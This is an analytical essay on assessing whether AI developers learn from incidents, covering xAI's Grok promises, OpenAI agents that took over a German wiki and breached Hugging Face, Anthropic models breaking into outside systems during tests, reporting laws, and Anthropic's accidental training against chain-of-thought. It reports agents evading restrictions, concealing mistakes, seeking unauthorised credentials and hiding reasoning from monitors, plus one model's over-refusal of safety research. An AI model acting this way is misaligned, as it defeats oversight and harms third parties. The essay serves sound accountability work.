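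Virginia and Oregon sued in November. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports Virginia's allegation that xAI's January statements were false or misleading because people could still make the images through Grok's separate app and website. Even if that is true, xAI may have kept its promise as worded, since the promise covered only X. *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (MadRobot, 2026) reports that New Mexico, in its complaint, says in the present tense that Grok produces such images in public replies on X. If Grok produced any of them after 14 January, xAI broke the promise. The company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, responded to the November suits by saying it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool.

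Ofcom is better placed than the states to check, because it announced its own audit of Grok on X for February and March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. In October, Ofcom narrowed its investigation to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints, and the case remains open.

Grok failed publicly again in August 2026, when it made false accusations against Musk and called for an assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) attributes the explanation in its headline to Grok. xAI has used Grok's account for official statements, so a person may have written the explanation. An assessor should find out before recording it as a stated cause, because a chatbot's explanation of its own malfunction is no evidence of what its developer knows.

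### The promises, marked

| xAI's promise | Prediction that could fail | Status in December 2026 | Later incidents it could have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish Grok's prompts and every change (May 2025) | Every standing instruction Grok receives is in the public files | Kept for the main prompt; broken on 7 July 2025 | None by itself; could have given warning in July 2025 |
| No prompt changes without review (May 2025) | A second person approves every instruction before it reaches Grok, and logs show it | Uncheckable | July 2025, if the checks covered the restored instructions |
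| 24/7 monitoring team (May 2025) | Staff stop rule-breaking behaviour within two hours of the first public example | Uncheckable | None, but could have shortened July 2025 and the image episode |
| Ban hate speech before Grok posts (July 2025) | Outside testers find none in a fixed monthly test | Uncheckable | Further antisemitic posts |
| Remove the old code and refactor the system (July 2025) | No retired instruction reaches Grok again | Uncheckable | Another failure like July 2025 |
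| No editing of real people in revealing clothing on X (January 2026) | A regulator's testers, using photographs of consenting adults, obtain no such image on X | Uncheckable until Ofcom or a court rules | Later images made on X, but not those made in the app or on the website |

The table rates only one promise "broken", and that rating depends on reading the promise strictly. xAI had promised that the public could review every prompt change, and it could not have published a change it did not know it was making. Most of the other promises are uncheckable because only xAI can see whether it kept them, so they should affect an assessor's judgment very little in either direction.

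xAI deserves more credit for publishing the prompts than for the other measures, because Virginia is using them against the company. The state's lawsuit quotes the published instructions, including one telling Grok to "assume good intent", as evidence that xAI chose weak safeguards.

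## Building an incident record when the developer holds most of the information

Once an assessor knows when the developer made its promises, they need a list of what went wrong before and after. The list will have gaps, because the developer is usually the first to see a failure and often decides whether anyone else hears about it. The number of known incidents therefore depends on how often the systems failed and how often someone noticed and reported it.

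METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, met this problem when it collected cases of agents misbehaving. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, 21 from the system cards (reports) that Anthropic issues with new models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic had published more, so these counts don't show that its agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's, or that Google's never do.

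### OpenAI's agents on a German wiki

On 24 May 2026, AI agents began writing to DseWiki, a German site for programmers that had taken about 20 edits in the previous decade. Within a month they had added roughly 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names. The agents were working on timed tasks OpenAI had set, and used the wiki to share answers and ways round the company's restrictions. When a moderator noticed in June and started deleting pages, the agents made backups. On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco began to browse the site at human speed, and the editing stopped the next day. These dates, reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), come from the Nightingale Collective, independent researchers who found the posts in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by agents.

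The public learned of the incident on 4 September, from the researchers' report and from Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and had kept quiet while they dealt with the July breach of Hugging Face. Four people said that attempts to investigate more widely had met resistance within the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged an investigation. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the incident on 5 September but did not say when it had learned of it. The article also reports a congressman's complaint that OpenAI had refused to answer when he and a colleague asked, after the Hugging Face breach, whether it knew of similar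 cases.

OpenAI said it had classified the episode as research. It had long treated misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended, as something to describe in technical publications, and it saw the wiki posts as another example of behaviour it had already documented. It handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident because the agents had compromised two companies' systems. This distinction has some logic, since anyone may edit an open wiki and the agents did not have to break into it. But classifying the wiki posts as research left a volunteer moderator to clean up after agents that nobody had identified to the moderator.

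On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six more incidents. In these, models had concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, uploaded files to public websites, or passed messages between training runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the new rules. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI has six business days to publish a case that is ready for disclosure and 12 to publish one that needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer, although the company may issue an early notice. Employees who want a case published and are overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

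The slow track is generally for complex cases that involve third parties. The wiki incident, which prompted the rules, involved a third party, so it might well have had no firm deadline under them. An assessor checking the two shorter deadlines should count from the day an employee flagged the case. If the count starts when the teams assign a track, they can gain time by delaying the assignment.

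### What each source misses

The wiki's moderator had the posts and their dates but could not be sure whose agents had written them. Victims often have this problem. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the July intrusion, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. A failure that stays inside a developer's network has no outside victim to report it.

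Independent researchers can search anything that is public, and in this case they inferred who was responsible from indirect evidence. About half the agents used names that suggested OpenAI, 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and the posts stopped right after the visits from OpenAI's network. What researchers find also depends on where they look. Within hours of the first report, volunteers were searching for more traces of the same agents, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that they kept finding new sites. Searches for one company's agents will mostly turn up incidents involving that company, which makes its record look worse than that of a developer nobody is investigating.

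Journalists can sometimes find out what a company knew internally, as Reuters did. But they depend on anonymous sources who may have a grievance, and they make mistakes. Fortune (2026), for example, dated the Hugging Face breach to August, a month after it happened.

Regulators receive reports that the public never sees. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki incident but would not say when. The date would be good evidence of when the company knew about the incident. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to share information privately with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but it is unclear how they use the agreement.

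Incident databases compile what others have reported, so they inherit the gaps in that reporting. The AI Incident Database relies on media reports, so it probably undercounts incidents, and its figures for past years keep changing, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns. The OECD's larger monitor lists about 19,660 incidents and hazards drawn from news articles, with AI-written summaries. It has two entries for the wiki incident. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) gives the start date as May 2023, which is three years too early. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), from two days later, combines the wiki incident with the attack on Hugging Face. Someone who counted entries without reading the underlying articles would conclude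 that OpenAI's agents took over a wiki in 2023 and again in 2026.

The assessor also needs to choose what to count. Anthropic describes four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems, but one of them consisted of four test runs, so the total is four or seven depending on the unit. The wiki incident could count as one failure, several websites or about 18,000 posts. Any of these units works if the assessor uses it throughout the record and for every developer.

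The remaining source is the developer's own disclosures, which have the most detail but also give the developer the most room to choose what to include. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found that developers and users report too little. American law does require listed companies to tell investors about material events. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) tested how much information about AI incidents reaches investors. They matched 307 of 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, to 21 companies listed in the United States. They then searched the annual, quarterly and current reports each company filed in the 12 months after an incident.

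An investor could recognise four of the 307 incidents (1.3%) from the filings. For three more, the company reported a lawsuit or other legal consequence without properly identifying the incident. For 278, the filings contained only general language about the same type of technology or harm, and for the remaining 22 they contained nothing related. To check for omissions, Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found no disclosures that their search had missed. Companies mainly disclosed incidents that had cost them money or led to legal proceedings. Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported one of about $478 million from its Cruise robotaxis.

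An assessor can infer little from a filing that doesn't mention an incident. The chance of finding no specific mention is about 98.7% when an incident is already in the database and 100% when nothing happened, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.01. The missing disclosures don't show that the companies broke the law, since most of the incidents may have been too small to matter to an investor. The study also excluded 243 incidents at private companies, which in those years included OpenAI and Anthropic.

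### Three dates for every entry

Every entry in the record needs the date the incident happened, the date the developer found it and the date it became public. News stories appear when an incident becomes public, so readers easily mistake the order of the stories for the order of the incidents.

To test for a recurrence, the assessor ignores publication dates and checks whether the later incident happened after the developer had found the earlier one and had a reasonable time to fix it.

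After the Hugging Face breach became public in July, OpenAI pledged to monitor its models more closely. Seven more incidents became public in September, which makes the company's year look very bad in order of publication, but at least two of them had ended before the breach. One was the wiki posts. The other was among the six incidents published on 16 September, and involved models uploading files to public hosting sites in October and January. Another of the six arose while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the breach, so it probably came earlier too. The other four should be recorded without a date of occurrence, and they can't count for or against OpenAI's July promises until someone supplies one.

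| Incident | Happened | Developer found it | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: models upload files to public sites | October 2025 and January 2026 | Probably after mid-March 2026 | 16 September 2026, by OpenAI |
| Anthropic: early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems during a test | January 2026 | August 2026 | After 31 August 2026, by Anthropic |
| OpenAI: agents take over the wiki | 24 May to 22 June 2026 | Probably by 21 June; certainly by 5 September | 4 September 2026, by researchers and Reuters |
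| OpenAI: agents breach Hugging Face | July 2026 | July 2026, after Hugging Face had stopped it | 16 July 2026, by Hugging Face; OpenAI's role some days later |

The first row includes "probably" because the sources conflict. OpenAI said it had observed the six incidents in the last six months, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October, 11 months before OpenAI's statement. Both can be right if the models uploaded the files in October and nobody at OpenAI noticed until spring.

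Putting the events in the right order can help or hurt the developer. The wiki incident came first, so it cannot be a recurrence of the Hugging Face breach, but the breach could be a recurrence of the wiki incident. OpenAI had probably found the wiki posts by 21 June, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Whether the breach counts as a recurrence depends on whether the two incidents share a cause and whether less than four weeks was enough time to fix it.

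The three dates also separate how quickly a developer notices an incident from how quickly it tells the public, which a single "delay" would combine. For the wiki, at most 28 days passed between the first post and the first visit from OpenAI's network, and another 75 passed before the public heard. OpenAI therefore noticed fairly quickly but was slow to disclose. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident, which is far worse, but then published it without waiting for a reporter to uncover it.

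### When more reports mean better detection

Suppose a developer has 100 incidents in one year and notices 10% of them, then has 60 the next year and notices 40%. Its reported incidents rise from 10 to 24 even though the real number falls by 40%, because the *detection rate*, the share of incidents that anyone notices, quadruples.

The best-known real example is Amy Edmondson's study of eight hospital units, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She expected better-led nursing teams to make fewer medication errors, but they had higher recorded error rates, apparently because their nurses felt safer admitting mistakes. In aviation, American pilots can report their own errors in confidence to a system that NASA runs, and doing so usually lets them avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. NASA warns users of its database not to treat the number of reports about a problem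 as a measure of how common it is. Chincholikar and Chawla cite research from other safety-critical fields indicating that incentives to report, and confidential or non-punitive ways of doing so, can strongly affect recorded incident rates.

Anthropic made a large and unusually well-documented effort to detect more of its incidents. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed three in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. It had used an AI agent, because it wanted to publish quickly, to search roughly 141,000 transcripts of test runs in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. In August, while assembling transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth incident, from January.

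The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which a Claude model then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The wider search found all four known cases, which is mildly reassuring. But a search that catches half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16, and Anthropic already knew about these four when it designed the search. The search looked for unauthorised internet access, so it could have missed other kinds of failure. It also covered only Anthropic's own files. The UK AI Security Institute reported a further incident from its testing of Claude Mythos 5, and that incident needs its own entry in the record.

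An assessor can't use the fourth incident to judge whether Anthropic's measures after July worked, because it happened half a year before them. But the first search missed it, so the original count of three was incomplete. The incident came to light partly because an outside investigator was about to see the files, which suggests that such investigations can be useful even before the investigator finds anything.

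A developer can always attribute a rise in its incident count to looking harder, but its own searching can't explain a rise in incidents that outsiders discovered, as with the wiki, or that would have become public anyway. For example, companies often announce that they have been broken into, as Hugging Face did. If such announcements double while use of the models stays the same, the most likely reason is that break-ins have doubled.

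The dates when incidents occurred also help test the defence that reports rose because detection improved. A harder search usually turns up a backlog, so many of the newly reported incidents should be old, and the count should fall once the developer has worked through them. If most of them happened after the supposed fix, better detection explains why they were found but not why the fix failed to prevent them. OpenAI can use that defence for the two older incidents among its six, which it published itself, though 12 days after outsiders had exposed the wiki posts. To earn full credit, a developer should publish how much it searched each time, as Anthropic did, so that others can work out whether incidents rose faster than search effort.

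### What the law makes visible

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have laws on reporting serious AI incidents, but none of these laws would have made the wiki incident public.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A "critical safety incident", in most cases one involving death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
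| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident at a frontier developer with over $500 million in annual revenue | 72 hours | The state |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A "serious incident" with a model that poses systemic risk | 2 to 15 days after the developer becomes aware, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its distinctive requirement is a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors might find incidents that nobody had reported.

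The Hugging Face breach did not trigger California's reporting duty because nobody was killed or injured and it fell far short of a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. One category of critical safety incident requires no actual harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, but it excludes evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. KQED takes the law to exclude the kind of test OpenAI was running. That reading is open to argument, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, but state officials also concluded that the breach was below the threshold. If it had qualified, OpenAI would have had to tell the state but would not have had to tell the public.

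European law goes further. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code of practice sets deadlines. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives these as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Nolan reports a limit of two days for the most severe incidents. OpenAI has signed the code, which weakens its complaint that no clear standard existed. But The Next Web accepts part of the complaint, because a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not clearly fit any of the code's categories. OpenAI reported both the wiki incident and the breach to the EU, but the public could not read either report.

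Zaheed Kara's policy brief for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, addresses these gaps. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published on 18 September 2026, makes seven proposals:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
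4. Require more reliable ways of telling whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, which give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second proposal would do the most for an incident record, because Anthropic's four incidents, the wiki posts and the Hugging Face breach all arose before release or in internal use. With better attribution, the wiki's moderator would have known where the posts came from, and the researchers would have had much less to investigate. The rule on preserving data is also important. Anthropic could find a January incident in August only because it still had the transcripts, and a developer that deletes its logs after 90 days will have a cleaner record because it can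 no longer find older incidents. Ezell and colleagues make a similar case for specifying what developers keep and give to investigators on request.

Safe harbours are the most contestable item. They would reduce the legal risk that discourages companies from writing down what went wrong, but they could also let a company escape the consequences of a failure by reporting it first, especially if the protection covers the negligence behind the incident as well as the act of reporting. With near-miss reporting, a regulator with a small staff could receive thousands of trivial reports and overlook the serious one.

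Any of these changes would also make the record less consistent over time. If a law begins to require reports of near misses, reported incidents will jump in its first year whether or not the systems have become more dangerous. An assessor should mark the date each reporting rule takes effect, including OpenAI's own rules of September 2026 and New York's of January 2027, and not compare raw counts from before and after it.

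## Deciding whether a later incident is the same failure

The dates in the record show which incidents came after a fix, but whether any of them repeats the original failure depends on how the assessor describes that failure. If the email assistant's March failure is described as "sending Anna Reid's test results to Anne Reed", it will probably never recur. If it is described as "mishandling information", almost anything the assistant gets wrong will be a repeat. The developer's defenders and critics can therefore reach opposite conclusions without saying anything false, because defenders can describe the failure narrowly and critics can describe it broadly.

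### Four levels of description

An assessor can describe most failures by the specific error, the safeguard that would have stopped it, the process that let the product go ahead without that safeguard, or the priorities behind that process. For example, a company's launch reviewers might never check where its AI assistant can send data, because managers cut the review short to meet a sales deadline.

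| Level | The March leak at this level | Does the June leak repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific error | The assistant confused two patients with similar names | No |
| Missing safeguard | Nothing checked data before it left the client's control | Yes |
| Process | The launch review did not ask where the assistant could send data | Yes |
| Priorities | Managers put a sales deadline ahead of the review | Yes, and so would most other faults in the product |

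The top and bottom rows are of little use to an assessor, as some invented figures show. At the level of priorities, suppose 90 out of 100 developers that had learned effectively would have a repeat within a year, compared with 97 out of 100 whose changes were insufficient. A repeat would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.08 in favour of insufficient change. At the level of the specific error, suppose the figures are 1 and 2 out of 100. A repeat would double the odds of insufficient change, but repeats would be rare, and the absence of one would have a ratio of only 1.01 in favour of effective learning. The middle levels are more useful. With the 10 and 40 out of 100 assumed earlier for the June leak, a repeat has a ratio of 4 in favour of insufficient change, and the absence of one has a ratio of 1.5 in favour of effective learning.

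### Choosing the level in advance

When the original failure becomes known, the assessor should choose the level at which to describe it, using only what people know at that point. A workable rule is to start with the missing safeguard and move to a broader level only on evidence. The process is the right level if the developer has blamed or changed a process, or if the same process had already let through a different failure. Priorities are the right level only if documents or testimony show that someone in authority put speed, cost or something else ahead of the safeguard. The specific error is the right level if the developer can show that a suitable safeguard existed and failed for an isolated reason.

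If the comparison starts with the safeguard, a developer can't benefit from describing its failure narrowly. A company that announces "we have fixed the confusion of names" still has to answer for the missing check.

The assessor can also test the description of a failure by listing a few imaginary incidents that would count as repeats and a few that would not. For the March leak, posting a client's file in a public chat would count, while giving a patient the wrong appointment time would not. If the assessor struggles to think of a fault that would not count, the description is too broad.

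The later incident has often already happened when an assessment begins. The assessor can then ask a colleague who has not heard of it to choose the level of description using the earlier documents. If that is impractical, the assessor should report the answer at two neighbouring levels. If the verdict differs between them, it depends as much on how the failure is described as on the developer.

### Root cause analysis

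Investigators usually use *root cause analysis* to find out which safeguard or process was missing. They begin with a timeline of events, leaving out explanations. They identify the direct cause, ask what made it possible, and then ask the same about each answer. Toyota's engineers made this famous as the "five whys", though five is only a rule of thumb. Because most incidents need several conditions at once, the answers form a branching tree. For each branch, investigators ask whether the incident would still have happened without that condition, and look for evidence. They stop when they reach root causes that the organisation can remove. They then search for the same conditions elsewhere, which nuclear engineers call checking the *extent of condition*.

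The March leak also depended on the similar names and the assistant's access to both patients' files. But an investigator who responded to the missing check by looking for other unchecked routes would have found the shared folder.

AI developers can sometimes test a suspected cause by experiment, which plane crash investigators seldom can. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks of its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes how the company dealt with a model that refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. Anthropic traced the refusals to an imbalance in the training data, which made the model refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. It showed that those features changed the refusal rate, then corrected the imbalance without adding any examples of safety research, although training on such examples would have been the easy patch. If refusals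 fall after such a change, that is good evidence about the cause, because the model was not trained on the kind of request being tested.

The method's best-known weakness is that investigators stop at a convenient cause. The method has no rule for when to stop asking why, so they tend to stop at a cause that is familiar, easy to fix and not embarrassing to anyone senior. xAI's "rogue employee" was a convenient cause in this sense, because it left open why one employee could change Grok's instructions without review. The opposite mistake is to keep asking until the answer is "commercial pressure", which influences nearly everything a company does.

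People also speak of "the" root cause when there were several. Anthropic believes a gap in the coverage of its training tasks was an important root cause of reckless behaviour by an early version of Mythos Preview, but says errors in building the tasks may have contributed. An investigator who stopped at the gap would have left those errors in place. Investigators can also rarely experiment on an organisation. They cannot rerun the launch with a longer review to see whether the leak still happens, so claims about processes and priorities rest on judgement, usually that of the company being investigated.

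### How courts compare accidents

American courts have faced a similar problem since the nineteenth century, because people injured by a product often want to tell the jury about others it has injured. Judges generally allow this only if the other accidents happened in *substantially similar* circumstances. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, treats accidents that fail this test as irrelevant, and considers the test especially important when the injured person is trying to prove a design defect. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire requires whoever offers the comparison to show the similarity, which it calls "a function of the theory of the case", meaning that how alike two accidents must be depends on what the earlier one is supposed to prove.

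The legal treatise *§ 9.06 Similar Happenings; Other Accidents* distinguishes between using an earlier accident to show that the company had notice of a danger and using it to show that the product was dangerous. Mondaq's *Alaska Federal Court Excludes Evidence of Not Substantially Similar Events* quotes a court's explanation that proving danger requires a high degree of similarity between the accidents, because such evidence bears directly on what the jury must decide.

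In one case, hot grease burned a worker while he was filtering it from a General Electric fryer. He offered as evidence about 15 files on other young employees burned doing the same job. He and one of the others had each dropped an object into the grease, but some of the accidents involved spills. The spills are weak evidence about what happens when an object falls in, but better evidence that General Electric had reason to investigate how people got burned while filtering grease.

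Assessors of AI developers can use the same distinction. A loose similarity between two incidents is enough to argue that the developer should have investigated after the first, but a fix can only be said to have failed if the incidents share a cause. For example, OpenAI could have learned from its experience with the German wiki that its agents were acting on outside websites, even if the Hugging Face breach had a different cause.

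Some of the legal test does not carry over to AI incidents. JD Supra describes a 2017 Maryland case, *Callahan v. Toys "R" Us*, in which the judge excluded other accidents because the plaintiffs had not shown that they involved the same model of product, the same defect and an explained cause. An assessor should still require the same defect and an explained cause, but not the same model, because AI developers replace their models so often. Judges must also either admit an accident or exclude it, partly to avoid confusing a jury, whereas an assessor can include a doubtful comparison and give it a likelihood ratio close to 1.

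A clean record needs similar scrutiny. In *Forrest v. Beloit*, a man injured on a papermaking machine lost at trial after two mill employees testified about an alleged absence of earlier accidents. The Third Circuit held that the judge should not have allowed that testimony and ordered a new trial. When a developer reports no further incidents, the assessor should likewise ask whether the conditions were comparable and whether anyone would have noticed an incident.

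### Why exposing a model's reasoning matters

Anthropic repeatedly exposed its Claude models' reasoning during training. These incidents are a good test of these methods because critics have called them a pattern, and the company has published enough for outsiders to check much of that claim.

During reinforcement learning, reward code scores each attempt the model makes at a task, known as an *episode*. The score sometimes comes from a preference model, which has learned to predict which answers people prefer. Suppose Claude writes in its chain of thought that it is about to cheat on a programming task, and then does. If the score depends only on the finished work, Claude gains nothing by leaving the plan unwritten. If the score also depends on the chain of thought, attempts that mention cheating may score lower. Claude can then earn a higher score by not cheating or by cheating without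 mentioning it, and training reinforces whichever it happens to do. Anyone who later monitors the model's reasoning will find fewer admissions of cheating but can't tell whether the model cheats less.

The harm from exposing the reasoning depends on how the scorer uses it. A program that only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total will ignore the reasoning, so exposure alone would do no harm. But Anthropic reports that preference models saw the reasoning in some of the Mythos Preview episodes, and a preference model could easily mark down an admission of cheating. The company does not know whether the exposure significantly affected how the model reasons. In a test where a model must complete a secret side task under observation, Mythos Preview succeeded unnoticed in about 3.8% of the cases with long chains of thought, compared with roughly none for earlier models. Anthropic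 sees this as a modest but notable gain in the model's ability to control what it writes. More general progress could also explain the result.

### Three exposures

The first exposure affected Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) acknowledges that some training pressure probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. Anthropic had no strict policy against such pressure, and staff had miscommunicated about it. They discovered this only because METR asked questions while reviewing the report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) adds that Anthropic first described the pressure as negligible, but investigated when METR requested details and found that it might not have been. METR began the review on 20 August and published it on 28 October, so Anthropic learned of the problem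 by 28 October at the latest.

Anthropic then reported that it had moved away from the practice in two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* states that nothing in that model's training should actively compromise the faithfulness of its reasoning. In the system card for its next large model, Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that reinforcement learning for all three models had included no rewards or penalties based on the content of their reasoning.

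The second exposure came with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A technical error let the scorer see chains of thought (CoT), according to the model's system card, which the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research cites in its essay *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, most of them near the end of training.

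Anthropic disclosed the third exposure in April 2026. A separate technical error had let reward code see the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. These episodes came from tasks in operating a computer through its screen, from office work, and from a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but the 8% figure is only for Mythos Preview.

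### Redwood's argument

Redwood argues from these incidents to a conclusion about Anthropic's processes in general. Its argument has five steps:

1. Anthropic exposed Claude's reasoning through two independent technical errors, after an earlier exposure that came from miscommunication.
2. When it noticed the first technical error, it should have changed its development process to prevent further exposures, and probably other mistakes as well.
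3. This would have been cheap.
4. Making more dangerous models safely will require many such details to go to plan. Developers must keep safety tests out of training, monitor all the important activity and secure their systems, while AI does more of the work and people check less of it.
5. A developer whose processes let these errors through cannot be confident that the rest of its development is going to plan, so outsiders should put less trust in its safety assessments.

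For the third step, Redwood estimates that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 would have taken one person a few hours, and that a process to catch most faulty tasks before training would have taken one person about two weeks. Redwood suggests that someone could have read 100 random examples of what the scorer received. If 8% of episodes were faulty, the chance of finding none in 100 is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. If the share in Opus 4.6 was only 1%, the sample would still have had a 63% chance of including one. Sampling would not have worked for the small exposure, because a 95% chance of finding a faulty episode would have required reading about 30,000 examples.

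Redwood also proposes altering the chain of thought, leaving the rest of the attempt unchanged, and checking whether the score changes. A developer could automate this test and run it on every training task, so it would depend less on luck.

These estimates come from outsiders, and Redwood calls its own account of events inside Anthropic wild speculation. It guesses that many groups were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for making sure they all hid the reasoning. Hindsight also makes any single check look easy. A training team could probably list dozens of possible mistakes, each needing two weeks of work to prevent, so a fair estimate would count the work needed for the whole list. But this argument was weak by February 2026, because METR had asked about this problem the previous year and Anthropic had just found another instance. By then, the check belonged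 near the top of any list.

The fifth step is the most doubtful. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 expresses little confidence that any leading model's reasoning fully and accurately shows how it thinks, and does not treat monitoring that reasoning as a reliable way to catch harmful intentions. Redwood accepts that protecting the reasoning was not a top priority for Anthropic, and does not consider the incidents representative of the company's safety work. It believes Anthropic tries harder on the parts its safety case depends on. If Redwood is right, carelessness in protecting the reasoning is weak evidence of carelessness in the rest of Anthropic's safety work.

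That reply is weaker because Anthropic wanted to rely on the reasoning. In October 2025 it wrote that it was moving away from the old practice to rely somewhat more on the reasoning in future assessments. The later exposures undermined that plan. Its reports on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview still depend on a more modest claim, that a model cannot do sophisticated step-by-step thinking about a subject without some of it appearing in the text.

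Anthropic has conceded much of Redwood's conclusion. In the April report, it acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant safety risks with Mythos Preview, but said they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". Redwood's title refers to inadequate processes, and on this point the two organizations disagree mainly about how soon the inadequacy will be dangerous.

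### Testing the order of events

Under the definition used here, the larger error is a recurrence of the smaller one only if it began after Anthropic had found the smaller one and had time to act. It very probably began before then, because both errors affected the training of Opus 4.6, and most of the exposure from the smaller error came near the end of that training. Unless the larger error also began at the very end, it was already present when Anthropic discovered the smaller one.

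The wording of Anthropic's reports fits this order. In its February report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic said without qualification that it did not train models in ways that would directly encourage their reasoning to look a particular way. In April, it wrote that it did not "generally" do so. Anthropic had probably not found the larger error by February, although in its February statement it also left out the small exposure in the Opus 4.6 system card.

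The second step of Redwood's argument therefore needs changing. Finding the small exposure could not have helped Anthropic prevent an error that already existed, but it was a reason to look for others. In a root cause analysis, this search is called an extent-of-condition check. It might have protected Mythos Preview, as Redwood also suggests. Whether Anthropic had time depends on when it found the small exposure and how much of Mythos Preview's training remained. At most about two months separated the disclosures, so the search may have come too late for much of that training.

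The order is different if we start from Opus 4. If Anthropic's statement about Opus 4.5 is accurate, both technical errors entered Anthropic's training after Opus 4.5, and therefore after METR's questions. Whether the errors share a cause with the Opus 4 exposure depends on how generally the cause is described.

| Earlier and later exposure | Same specific error | Same missing safeguard | Same process | Later one began after time to fix |
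|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, then either technical error | No | Partly | Yes | Probably |
| Small exposure, then larger error | No | Probably | Probably | Very probably not |

The entry is "partly" because an automatic test of what the scorer could see would have caught the technical errors, but might have changed nothing for Opus 4. Anthropic had no strict policy against the pressure at the time, so staff could have seen the warning and carried on. All three exposures are alike at the level of process, because in each one Anthropic did not reliably know what its training was rewarding. The rule for choosing a level allows that description, because in October 2025 the company itself blamed miscommunication between its staff.

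The exposures therefore include a recurrence if the assessor counts from Opus 4 and describes the failure by its process. Because that description is open to dispute, a likelihood ratio of about 2 in favour of insufficient change seems fairer than the 4 assigned to the June leak. A ratio of 2 lowers a 50% prior for effective learning to 33%, and a 20% prior to 11%.

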